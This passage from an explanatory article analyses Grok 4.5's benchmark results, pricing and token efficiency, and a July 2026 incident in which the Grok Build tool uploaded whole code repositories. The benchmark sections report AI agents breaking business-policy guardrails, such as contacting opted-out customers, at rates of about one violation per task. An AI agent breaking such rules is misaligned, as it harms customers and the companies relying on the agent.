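| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in the terminal | 16% | 81.6% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service | 14% | 33% |
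| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 12% | 42.7% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Knowledge of facts | 8% | 52% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | 55.0% |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 6% | 93.1% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% | 79.3% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% | 15.4% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not giving a wrong answer when it lacks the right one | 4% | 46% |

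The office, banking and AA-Omniscience scores date from the launch. The others come from Artificial Analysis's model page, which uses a revised version of the long-document test. The terminal score supports SpaceXAI's figure of 83.3%, differing from it by only one or two of the 89 tasks.

Grok 4.5 scored 54 overall, against 60 for Fable 5, 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 had scored 38, behind at least four open-weights models from Chinese companies. Grok 4.5 passed all of them and Google's Gemini models, although GLM-5.2 was only three points behind.

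Fourth place lasted a day, until GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both came in above Grok 4.5 and left it sixth at best.

Grok 4.5's overall score later rose to about 56, with no sign that the model had changed. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade the answers and adopted a newer version of τ³-Banking, which raised scores slightly. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the new Grok 4.6 a score of 61, five points more than Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 now scores 42.1% on τ³-Banking, up from 33%. Because τ³-Banking has a weight of 14%, that increase alone would add about 1.3 points to the overall score.

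### The Coding Agent Index

The Coding Agent Index scores a model and its harness together. When Grok 4.5 launched, the index was a simple average of three tests: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the codebase questions of SWE-Atlas-QnA. Grok 4.5 in Grok Build scored 76, the same as GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 in Claude Code scored one point higher, but considers Grok 4.5's low price more important than gaps of this size.

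Grok 4.5's tie with GPT-5.5 depends on the harness. The index used DeepSWE 1.0, on which Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% in Grok Build. If the index used version 1.1 in the common harness, where Grok 4.5 scored 53%, Grok 4.5's index score would fall by three points and GPT-5.5's would rise by about one.

Scores from different months are also hard to compare. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points in May to 76 in July because Artificial Analysis replaced one of the three tests in June. Grok 4.5 also scored 76, which is 13 points more than Cursor's earlier model, Composer 2.5, scored in May. The real improvement was probably much smaller, since GPT-5.5 was only two points ahead of Composer 2.5 in May.

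The firm changed the index again later in July. SWE-Atlas-QnA had given partial credit for answers that met some of the grading criteria, and now an answer had to meet all of them. Grok 4.5's score could therefore fall without the model having become worse.

### Office work and banking

GDPval-AA v2 uses 220 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the agent gets the task's files, a Linux computer and web search, and has up to 250 turns to produce the documents. A language model from a panel of three then compares the agent's work with another model's, without knowing which model produced which. These comparisons produce an Elo rating on a scale that sets human performance at 1000.

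Grok 4.5's rating of 1543 placed it fourth, between Opus 4.8 at 1600 and GLM-5.2 at 1513. Under the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer its work to Opus 4.8's about 42% of the time. Grok 4.5 scored far above Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI cites slightly later ratings of 1535 and 1085 for the two models, which give Grok 4.5 a 93% chance of beating Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3's rating of 1500 in the spring came from the old version of the test, which used a different scale.

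By the same formula, judges would prefer Grok 4.5's work to a human professional's about 96% of the time. That probably overstates its ability to do the job. The judges are language models, which may reward a polished document and miss a mistake that an accountant would catch. Each task is also self-contained, so the agent never has to ask a colleague what the client wants.

Artificial Analysis now lists Grok 4.5 at 1388. The new score again reflects a change of scale, because the firm used to set human performance at 1000 and now sets one DeepSeek model at 1600.

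Arena sites rate models by having people vote between two models' answers. ApX, which collects ratings from other sites, lists Grok 4.5 at 1466 on Text Arena and 1553 on WebDev Arena. Each arena has its own scale, so these ratings can't be compared with each other or with GDPval-AA.

τ³-Banking simulates customer support at a financial company. The agent has to find the relevant rules in a large, disorganized collection of documents and then carry out the request with several software tools, as described in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a page that also lists the firm's other tests. Grading depends on the state of the company's database at the end. Suppose a customer reports a stolen card and wants a new one sent to a different address. If the rules require an identity check before any change of address, an agent that skips the check could leave the wrong address in the database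 and fail, however helpful its reply.

Grok 4.5 had the highest score at launch, 33%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 31% and Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at about 27%. GPT-5.6 Sol overtook it a day later by less than half a point. This was one of Grok 4.5's best results relative to its rivals, but it still failed two-thirds of the tasks, far too many for a bank to leave it unsupervised.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

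AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows without letting it use search tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They chose questions that only an expert would be likely to answer. The model is told to answer only if it is confident.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A grading model would mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. If the model being tested said it was not certain, the grader would record the question as not attempted.

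Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets fully right. It rose from 35% for Grok 4.3 to 52% for Grok 4.5. The hallucination rate leaves those questions out. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The second figure, which drew criticism at launch, rose from 25% to 54%. Grok 4.5 failed to answer 48% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 54% of those, so it was wrong on about 26% of all questions (0.48 × 0.54). The same calculation for Grok 4.3 gives about 16% (0.65 × 0.25).

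| Out of 100 questions | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong | 16 | 26 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 49 | 22 |

Grok 4.5 gave a definite answer far more often than Grok 4.3, with 17 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis considers it common for larger models to have more knowledge but also answer more confidently.

A definite answer from Grok 4.5 was about as reliable as one from Grok 4.3. Excluding partly correct answers, about a third of each model's answers were wrong. Grok 4.5's hallucination rate, double that of Grok 4.3, is still a weakness because Grok 4.3 was much better at declining questions it could not answer.

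Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Grok 4.5 scored 26 on the firm's Omniscience Index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, up from 18 for Grok 4.3. But Grok 4.3 comes out ahead if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The harm could easily exceed that in legal research, where one invented case can ruin a filing.

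The 54% rate was also not unusual compared with the previous year's rates. Jackson and colleagues measured 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, each with an accuracy of 39%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best Omniscience Index of the models they tested, at 4.8.

These results had almost no effect on Grok 4.5's Intelligence Index score, because the gain in accuracy added about 1.4 points and the higher hallucination rate subtracted about 1.2. Nearly all of the 16-point improvement over Grok 4.3 therefore came from the other eight tests.

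SpaceXAI reports a hallucination rate of 0.98% for Grok 4.5 in its model card, against 1.14% for GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Opus 4.8. The test measures how often a model makes unsupported or invented claims in a single reply to a request for information. A separate grader checks each reply against known facts or retrieved sources.

This figure and the 54% can both be correct. AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be hard, and its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. SpaceXAI's rate appears to cover all replies, including those to easy questions. SpaceXAI's test may also have let the model search for answers, since this group of results covers both factual reliability and answers with search tools, according to the card.

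SpaceXAI has not published the questions or said whether 0.98% is a share of replies or of individual claims. If a model writes 100 replies with 20 claims each, and 20 replies contain one false claim, its rate is 20% by reply but 1% by claim. The result suggests that Grok 4.5 rarely invents facts under SpaceXAI's test conditions, but it doesn't justify trusting the model on obscure questions without a search tool.

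### Business software and its rules

Zapier, whose product connects business applications, built AutomationBench to test routine office automation. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes tasks that can involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service at once. The agent has to work out how to operate each application, follow a policy document and put the right data in the right place.

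Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks from this benchmark in 40 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. According to its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), the grading software checks objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed.

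Suppose an agent has to email 50 customers about a price change and update their records, but must not contact anyone who has opted out of emails. It scores zero if it completes every update but also emails one opted-out customer, while it still gets partial credit if it updates only half the records and breaks no rule.

Handy AI reports that Grok 4.5 scored 51.4%, ahead of Fable 5 at 48.6% and Opus 4.8 at 48.5%. The 51.4% is an average of partial scores, not the share of tasks the model finished. Each model attempted each task once, and the standard error of the difference between two models could be as high as 2.8 points. Grok 4.5's lead over Fable 5 is also 2.8 points, so it could be due to chance. Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work, because Anthropic's filters caused Opus 4.8 to take over in about 18% of tasks.

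Grok 4.5 broke more rules than Opus 4.8, averaging 0.63 violations per task against 0.55 over 657 tasks. Grok 4.5 could still get the higher score because a task scores zero whether the agent breaks one rule or five. Its violations may have been concentrated in fewer tasks, or it may have completed more objectives in the tasks where it broke no rules.

Handy AI called Grok 4.5's violation rate the worst in its comparison set and warned against using the model near live financial or customer systems. But GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher rate, at 0.66 violations per task, and Qwen3.7 Plus had 1.26. The warning is still sensible, and it applies to the other models too. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the lowest rate in the launch comparison, broke almost one rule for every two tasks.

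By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had reached 79.3% on this benchmark. Artificial Analysis now lists Grok 4.5 at 57.9%.

Grok 4.5 did less well on a similar test, EnterpriseOps-Gym, from the software company ServiceNow. The test has 1,117 tasks in areas such as human resources and technical support, and an agent must pass every check in a task to succeed at it. In one task, the agent must mark two technical incidents as resolved but not closed. If it closes them, it fails the task, even if it does everything else correctly.

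Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 took an average of 17.4 turns per task, while Fable 5 needed 6.5. Grok 4.5 sometimes got stuck calling the same tools repeatedly. SpaceXAI's claim that the model gets results in half as many steps as other leading models may hold for coding, where Grok 4.5 had most of its training, but it doesn't hold on this test. Grok 4.5's current score is 40.8%, below the July scores of Fable 5 (51%), GPT-5.5 (47%) and Opus 4.8 (44%).

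### Finance, consulting and law

Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark tests long professional assignments in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports a pass@1 of 34.2% for Grok 4.5, which is twice Grok 4's 17.0% but ranks seventh overall. Fable 5 scored 43.3%, GPT-5.5 38.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.7%.

Grok 4.5 did best in consulting, at 39.9%, and worst in corporate law, at 25.4%. Its average score on the legal tasks was higher, at 52.2%, because it often met many requirements but missed at least one. Mercor sees this as the model's biggest opportunity to improve. A lawyer would still have to check each document for anything missing.

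Grok 4.5 did better on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, where it ranked second. That rank is uncertain because the 6-point margin of error is at least as large as the gaps to Fable 5 above it and Opus 4.8 below it. Grok 4.5 scored 65.0% on tasks that involve connecting several services, the highest score Mercor had recorded for any model, and 37.3% on diagnosing failures, the third-highest.

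In *Harvey LAB*, Mercor's run of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Grok 4.5 scored 10.7%, behind Fable 5 (14.4%) but ahead of Opus 4.8 (9.4%) and GPT-5.5 (4.1%). This supports the claim that Grok 4.5 was competitive at legal work, but not SpaceXAI's claim that it ranked first on the benchmark.

The result does not disprove SpaceXAI's claim, because testers run the benchmark in different ways. Vals AI, which also runs it, warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. In Artificial Analysis' current version, work with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, by Artificial Analysis, explains that Harvey had found hallucinations to be a main factor in which documents lawyers preferred. Such a rule could hurt Grok 4.5, which often answered wrongly on AA-Omniscience, although the legal tasks supply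 the documents it needs.

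## Price, speed and tokens used per task

SpaceXAI promised at launch that Grok 4.5 would deliver "the highest intelligence per unit of time and cost". The price per token is a poor guide to the final bill. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) argues that cost per task is a better measure, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them.

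### The price list

Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Cached input (text the model has already processed in a recent request) cost $0.50 per million tokens at launch. All three rates double for requests above 200,000 input tokens, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects model prices. Cursor also sold a fast version at $4 for input and $18 for output, but did not say in the announcement how fast it was.

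These were the July 2026 prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $0.50 | $6 |
| Grok 4.5, requests above 200,000 tokens | $4 | $1 | $12 |
| Grok 4.5, Cursor's fast version | $4 | – | $18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | – | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | – | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | – | $30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1 | $50 |

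Axios reported the input and output prices for Opus 4.8 and Luna, and Kan and colleagues reported those for GPT-5.5. The Sol prices come from DoiT, a cloud-services company, and the Fable 5 prices come from Zed, a code editor that resells other companies' models.

Grok 4.5 was far cheaper than the leading models for new input and output, but its cached input cost the same as that of Opus 4.8, whose rate is listed in LLM Reference's *Claude Opus 4.8 on Anthropic*. The cached rate matters a lot for agents because they send the same text repeatedly.

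SpaceXAI has since cut its cached input price to $0.30, and Cursor has cut the fast version's output price to $12. OpenAI's flagship, Sol, also became cheaper, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists it at $4 for input and $20 for output.

### What the output cost on SWE-Bench Pro

SpaceXAI's main evidence for the model's efficiency was a chart of output tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. Grok 4.5 produced an average of 15,954 per task and Opus 4.8 produced 67,020. At list prices, that comes to:

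Grok 4.5: 15,954 × $6 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.10

Opus 4.8: 67,020 × $25 / 1,000,000 ≈ $1.68

Opus 4.8's output therefore cost 17.5 times as much. It used 4.2 times as many tokens, and each token cost 4.2 times as much.

Opus 4.8 also solved more of the tasks, 69.2% against 64.7% for Grok 4.5. DoiT accounts for this by dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate. The expected cost per solved task is then about $0.15 for Grok 4.5 and $2.42 for Opus 4.8, so Opus still costs 16 times as much.

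The formula counts only the token cost of failures and assumes that a model will eventually solve any task if it keeps trying. In practice, somebody also has to notice that the code is wrong. Grok 4.5 fails about 0.55 times for every task it solves, and Opus 4.8 about 0.45 times. On these figures, Opus becomes cheaper once each failure costs more than about $23 of a programmer's time, which could easily happen if a faulty change takes half an hour to find.

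Each model ran at its highest effort setting, which is high for Grok 4.5 and max for Opus 4.8, but a programmer can choose a cheaper setting for Opus. In later tests by Artificial Analysis, Opus 4.8 used about half as many tokens at high effort as at max. If its output on SWE-Bench Pro fell by the same proportion, Opus would cost about $0.86 per attempt, nine times as much as Grok 4.5. Its success rate would probably fall a little too.

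The calculation's biggest omission is input. A coding agent reads far more than it writes, and the companies charge for every token it reads.

### The measured cost of a coding task

Artificial Analysis included input when it measured the cost of the tasks in its Coding Agent Index at launch:

| Model and harness | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
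| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 1.9 million | $2.49 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.2 million | $5.07 | $0.82 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 7.2 million | $11.80 | $1.64 |

GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per task as Grok 4.5, and Fable 5 cost almost five times as much. These savings are large, but much smaller than the factor of 17.5 for output alone. GPT-5.5 used 3.3 times as many tokens as Grok 4.5, but its average cost per token was lower, even though its list prices for new input and output are much higher.

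Caching is the most likely explanation. By the fiftieth step of a job, nearly all of each request is text the model has already processed. The provider can store the results of that processing and charge less for the repeated text. Handy AI reports that Grok 4.5's competitors charge 1–10% of their normal input price for cached text, while SpaceXAI charged 25%. A long session can therefore have a low average price per token even on an expensive model.

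Suppose Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 do the same job with exactly the same number of tokens. Anthropic also charges $6.25 per million tokens to store new text in the cache for five minutes, so that rate replaces the usual $5 for new input:

| | Tokens | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,500,000 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| New input | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.63 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.12 | $0.50 |
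| Total | | $1.07 | $1.88 |

Opus 4.8 costs 1.75 times as much as Grok 4.5 here, although its output price is more than four times as high. The rest of Grok 4.5's advantage must come from using fewer tokens. At the later cached rate of $0.30, Grok 4.5's total would fall to $0.77.

Artificial Analysis did not include Opus 4.8 in its launch comparison of coding costs, but it did in later results. Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとGrok Build* and Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build* cover the version of the index used in August and September:

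| Model and effort | Index score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 64 | 3.6 million | $2.44 | 15.5 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 52 | 16.1 million | $5.92 | 15.8 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 58 | 9.2 million | $3.78 | 12.7 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 62 | 17.9 million | $7.72 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 61 | 12.2 million | $4.75 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 57 | 16.0 million | $1.51 | 8.0 |
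| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 64 | 8.0 million | $3.85 | 6.2 |
| Fable 5, max | 67 | 13.9 million | $11.69 | 23.5 |

The token counts for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are all about twice the launch figures, but the models' costs and the ratios between their token counts have hardly changed. The firm probably changed how it counts tokens.

At max effort, Opus 4.8 cost 3.2 times as much as Grok 4.5, and at high effort it cost 1.5 times as much. The fairest comparison may be with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, which had the same index score as Grok 4.5 and cost 1.6 times as much. Grok 4.5 was inexpensive for its ability, but it was only roughly a third cheaper than a well-chosen rival.

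Other capable models cost less per task than Grok 4.5. Luna cost $1.51 per task at max effort despite using more than four times as many tokens, but it scored seven points lower. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task on the first version of the index.

All these figures use API prices. Many programmers pay for a subscription instead, so how much usage their plan includes matters more to them. Cursor included Grok 4.5 in its plans and extended its launch offer of double usage through 21 July.

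The model was also cheap outside coding. At launch it cost $0.31 per task on the Intelligence Index, less than GLM-5.2 and a fifth as much as Claude Sonnet 5 at max effort. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists Grok 4.5 at $1.04 per task on a later version of the index and Sonnet 5 at $1.79 at high effort. SpaceXAI had not raised its prices, so the increase probably reflects longer tasks.

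### Twice the efficiency and half the steps

SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 was about twice as token-efficient as comparable leading models. Outside measurements support this and show an even larger advantage over some rivals. On the launch coding tasks, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 used more than three times as many tokens as Grok 4.5. On the Intelligence Index, Grok 4.5 produced about 14,000 output tokens per task, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8.

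The claim also holds against GPT-5.6 Sol, which used 2.2 times as many tokens as Grok 4.5 to reach the same index score. At medium effort, Sol scored two points lower and still used 1.6 times as many.

The evidence is more mixed for the claim that Grok 4.5 solves tasks in under half as many steps. It averaged 60.7 turns on the coding tasks, compared with 112.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort and 152.1 at xhigh effort for Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model. In Artificial Analysis' earlier run, *Grok Build vs. Kimi Code CLI*, Grok 4.5 took 60.9 turns and Moonshot's Kimi K3 took 124.6. Grok 4.5 needed under half as many turns as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but slightly more than half as many as Sol. None of these three models appeared in SpaceXAI's launch charts. On ServiceNow's office tasks, Grok 4.5 took far more turns than Fable 5.

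The two claims largely describe the same advantage. Because the harness resends the conversation at every turn, total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. Opus 5 took 2.5 times as many turns as Grok 4.5, so it would be expected to use about 6.3 times as many tokens, close to the measured 6.0 times.

### Eighty tokens a second

SpaceXAI advertised 80 output tokens per second. Early testers Handy AI and Osmani reported higher speeds, about 90 and 110 respectively. Artificial Analysis later measured 60 in one test, and its *Grok 4.5 (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* reported 67 in late October. Speed depends on how busy the provider's machines are, so both the claim and the lower figures may have been accurate at the time.

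Grok 4.5 generated 60 tokens per second, slightly faster than Opus 4.8, which generated 56 according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 102, but at max effort it took 92 seconds to begin its answer in that test, compared with 11 for Grok 4.5. A 500-token answer therefore took 97 seconds with Sol and 19 with Grok 4.5.

On coding tasks, however, Grok 4.5 was slower than Sol. It took 15.5 minutes per task, while Sol took 10.2 at max effort and 6.2 at high. At max effort, Sol used almost twice as many turns as Grok 4.5 but averaged about five seconds per turn, compared with 15 for Grok 4.5.

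Opus 4.7 took 15.8 minutes at max effort, almost exactly as long as Grok 4.5, although it solved fewer of the tasks. Musk's description of Grok 4.5 as "much faster" than Opus 4.7 does not fit this result either. Grok 4.5 took about a third less time than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did at max effort.

### When the price advantage shrinks

When a request exceeds 200,000 tokens, the higher rates apply to all of its tokens. At launch prices, input cost about $0.10 for a request with 199,000 cached tokens and about $0.20 for one with 201,000. Running an agent just above the limit for 30 steps would therefore cost about $3 more than running it just below. That difference is more than the average cost of a task on the Coding Agent Index.

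If every request in the hypothetical job above exceeded the limit, Grok 4.5's cost would double to $2.14, more than the $1.88 for Opus 4.8 at its standard rates. Osmani warned that agents working on large repositories would often be in this higher tier.

The average coding task on the index probably stayed well below the limit. Even the higher count of 3.6 million tokens, divided by 60.7 turns, is about 59,000 tokens per turn. A programmer can also start a new session or have the agent summarize the old one before it reaches the limit.

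Grok 4.5's price advantage shrinks most when caching works well, because repeated text is then cheap on every model. Caching sometimes fails because a provider sends the next request to a machine that doesn't have the stored text. Processing 100,000 tokens again then costs $0.20 on Grok 4.5 and at least $0.50 on Opus 4.8, compared with $0.05 on either model when caching works. Grok 4.5 had a cache hit rate of 92% on the coding tasks, so most of its repeated input got the discount.

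### Whether the price covers the cost

SpaceXAI's announcement gives the price of Grok 4.5 but not the cost of running it. A rough test is whether SpaceX could earn as much from a GPU by running Grok 4.5 on it as by renting it out. Anthropic's rental contract works out to about $5.30 per GPU per hour, and Google's to about $11.50.

Artificial Analysis calculates an average price of $1.21 per million tokens for Grok 4.5, using the later cached rate and a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. At that price, each GPU would have to process 4.4 to 9.5 million tokens an hour for its revenue to match its rental cost. That includes about 120 to 260 output tokens per second, or two to five simultaneous replies at the measured speed of 60 tokens per second each.

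Providers normally process many requests together, so a busy cluster could plausibly earn more than that. Idle chips would earn nothing, and the calculation leaves out staff, training and the free use SpaceXAI offered at launch. It also assumes that customers pay the API price, but heavy subscription users may pay much less per token.

SpaceXAI has kept the basic price at $2 and $6 and cut the cached rate, which suggests that it doesn't lose a lot of money on every request. But it might also accept losses to win back developers after Grok's use on OpenRouter collapsed. The AI segment's 2025 operating loss doesn't show whether requests lose money, because it predates the model and covers much more than running Grok.

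## 12 to 15 July 2026: Grok Build found to be uploading whole code repositories

Four days after Grok 4.5 launched, a security researcher reported that Grok Build was copying programmers' whole repositories to SpaceXAI's cloud storage, including files the agent had never opened. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) traced the copies to the tool's upload code. The fault was in Grok Build, not Grok 4.5, so programmers who used the model in a different harness were not running the upload code.

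Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*, which draws on an article in The Register, dates the report to Sunday, 12 July. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* dates it to Saturday. Two users told The Stack that they had since found what looked like uploads of private repositories in their logs.

### Intercepting the traffic

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of Grok Build on a Mac. The program encrypts what it sends, so the researcher routed its traffic through mitmproxy, a tool that decrypts each message, records it and passes it on. This only worked because cereblab had set the computer to trust mitmproxy's certificate. The test projects contained fake passwords and a unique marker in each file. If a marker turned up in the recorded traffic, cereblab knew which file it had come from.

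Grok Build sent data through two channels. One carried the usual requests to the model, including the contents of any files the agent had opened. The other carried material to a Google Cloud storage area called `grok-code-session-traces`. That name appeared both in text inside the program and in a file it had prepared for upload.

In one test, cereblab ran Grok Build on a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never read:

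| | Requests to the model | Storage uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 192 KB | 5.10 GiB |
| After the account reached its usage limit | Refused | Still accepted |

The storage channel carried about 27,800 times as much data as the model channel. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* puts the ratio at 26,000, apparently calculated from the rounded figures. cereblab stopped recording while the uploads were still running, so the test does not show whether all 12 GB would have been uploaded.

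The usage limit provided some of the best evidence that the model was not responsible for the uploads. After the server first refused a model request for exceeding the limit, it accepted 76 more storage requests, so Grok Build kept uploading the repository even when Grok 4.5 could not answer.

### The file the agent never opened

cereblab then checked what the uploads contained. The researcher planted a marked file in a real project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build uploaded a Git bundle, a single file that holds a repository and its history. cereblab extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic and rebuilt the project from it with an ordinary Git command. All 47 files were there, including the planted one, whose marker was intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

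The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the recording doesn't show the model ignoring an instruction. In a separate run with a similar instruction, cereblab found no trace of the forbidden file in the requests to the model, so Grok 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction. More careful prompts could not have prevented the upload, because the upload code did not depend on the model's decisions.

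The agent sometimes opened files containing passwords. When it read one of cereblab's, Grok Build sent the fake passwords to the model unmasked and also put them in an archive for storage. Any cloud agent that opens such a file risks sending passwords to the model, but the archive also left a lasting copy with SpaceXAI.

### Deleted passwords and untracked files

The bundles also included each project's Git history, which can contain passwords that have been deleted from the current files. If a programmer commits a settings file containing a database password and later deletes the password, Git keeps the earlier version so that programmers can go back to it. Anyone with the history can recover the password and use it if it still works. The Hacker News therefore advised users to replace any password or key that had ever been in a repository's history, as well as any in its current files.

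The Hacker News also reassured users that files they had never committed stayed out of the bundle. That is true of Git bundles in general, but Grok Build may have uploaded more than the bundle. cereblab had not tested files that Git was set to ignore. The user wetlink, commenting under cereblab's report, found 339 entries in a local log for copies of code waiting to be uploaded. The copies were compressed archives made before and after each of the agent's turns, and in one session the folder was the user's entire home directory. The log entries don't prove that the uploads succeeded. Another user, quoted in Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026), reported seeing Grok Build upload SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database, and family photos and videos from a home directory.

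### Why "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads

Before the planted-file test, cereblab had turned off the "Improve the model" switch in Grok's account settings, but Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway. The switch controls whether the company may train on a user's data. A separate setting on SpaceXAI's server determined whether Grok Build uploaded code, and the server continued to report that uploads were enabled.

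Users could block the uploads, though few would have known how. wetlink found that the line `disable_codebase_upload = true` in Grok Build's local configuration file stopped repository uploads even when other settings forced uploads on. cereblab found no description of the upload system in the installation script or quickstart guide, but did not search all of the company's documentation.

According to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool by claiming that "nothing from your codebase" went to its servers during a session. That was untrue even without the second channel, because ordinary requests to the model also sent code to those servers.

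### The limits of the test and the comparison with other tools

cereblab showed that the code left the computer and that SpaceXAI's server accepted it for storage. The researcher did not show that SpaceXAI trained on the code, and said so. Nor does the test show that any employee read it. Both would have happened on SpaceXAI's side, where a recording made on a user's computer can't reach. The Cursor records that went into Grok 4.5's training came from a separate collection.

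cereblab also ran rival tools. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex uploaded no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool uploaded none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task, so that result is incomplete.

The Stochastic Parrot repeated the comparison in October with newer versions of the three tools, running each three times. It found neither the planted markers nor a bundle in any of the nine runs. The largest upload outside the model channel was about 400 KB of usage statistics from Codex, with no file contents. The evidence is fairly weak because the site is machine-run, used a Claude model as its judge and tried only one prompt on one computer. Still, the results agree with cereblab's and fill part of the gap for Gemini.

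A coding tool also doesn't need to upload source code to make a large project searchable. Gergely points out that Cursor indexes a project on the user's computer and sends embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text) to its server. SpaceXAI was already working closely with Cursor and could have asked how it did this.

### 13 July: the switch and the promise of deletion

On Monday, 13 July, Grok Build stopped uploading repositories, although users had not installed an update. cereblab ran the same version six more times and recorded no storage requests. The server was now sending an instruction to disable the uploads. The developer Peter Dedene saw the same instruction on his own account, so SpaceXAI had not disabled uploads only for cereblab.

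The change took effect quickly and protected people who never update their software, but SpaceXAI could reverse it just as quietly. The Hacker News cites an analysis of a later version, 0.2.99, which found that the upload code was still in the program and was disabled only by an instruction from the server.

SpaceXAI responded on X the same day. It said it never kept code or session records from business teams or API key users with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company does not store customers' data. Other users could type `/privacy` in Grok Build to turn off retention and delete data already stored.

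Musk went further and promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". In another post, he asked users to allow some data retention, saying that it helped with debugging and that the company always respected their privacy settings.

cereblab tested `/privacy` and reported on 14 July that it changed what SpaceXAI kept, without blocking what Grok Build sent. The researcher also objected to the company's presenting the command as the remedy, as CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reports. The server's instruction had stopped the uploads for everyone, whether or not they had opted out. In cereblab's view, uploading should have been off by default.

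In its fuller statement, published with the source code on 15 July, SpaceX said that all users had "always had the ability to disable data upload" and that the tool had respected their choice. This may be technically correct if it refers to the configuration file, but it is misleading about what ordinary users could do, because the switch they were most likely to find did not affect the uploads and `/privacy` only dealt with retention.

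The statement acknowledged that Grok Build had kept data by default for users without zero data retention. SpaceX said that it had changed this default on 12 July and that Grok Build now protected privacy more than other major coding products did. The comparison had some basis, since Anthropic had begun keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days for safety work, even for some businesses with zero-retention agreements, according to Axios. But keeping requests for a month is very different from copying a whole repository that the agent did not need.

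### 15 July: Grok Build becomes open source

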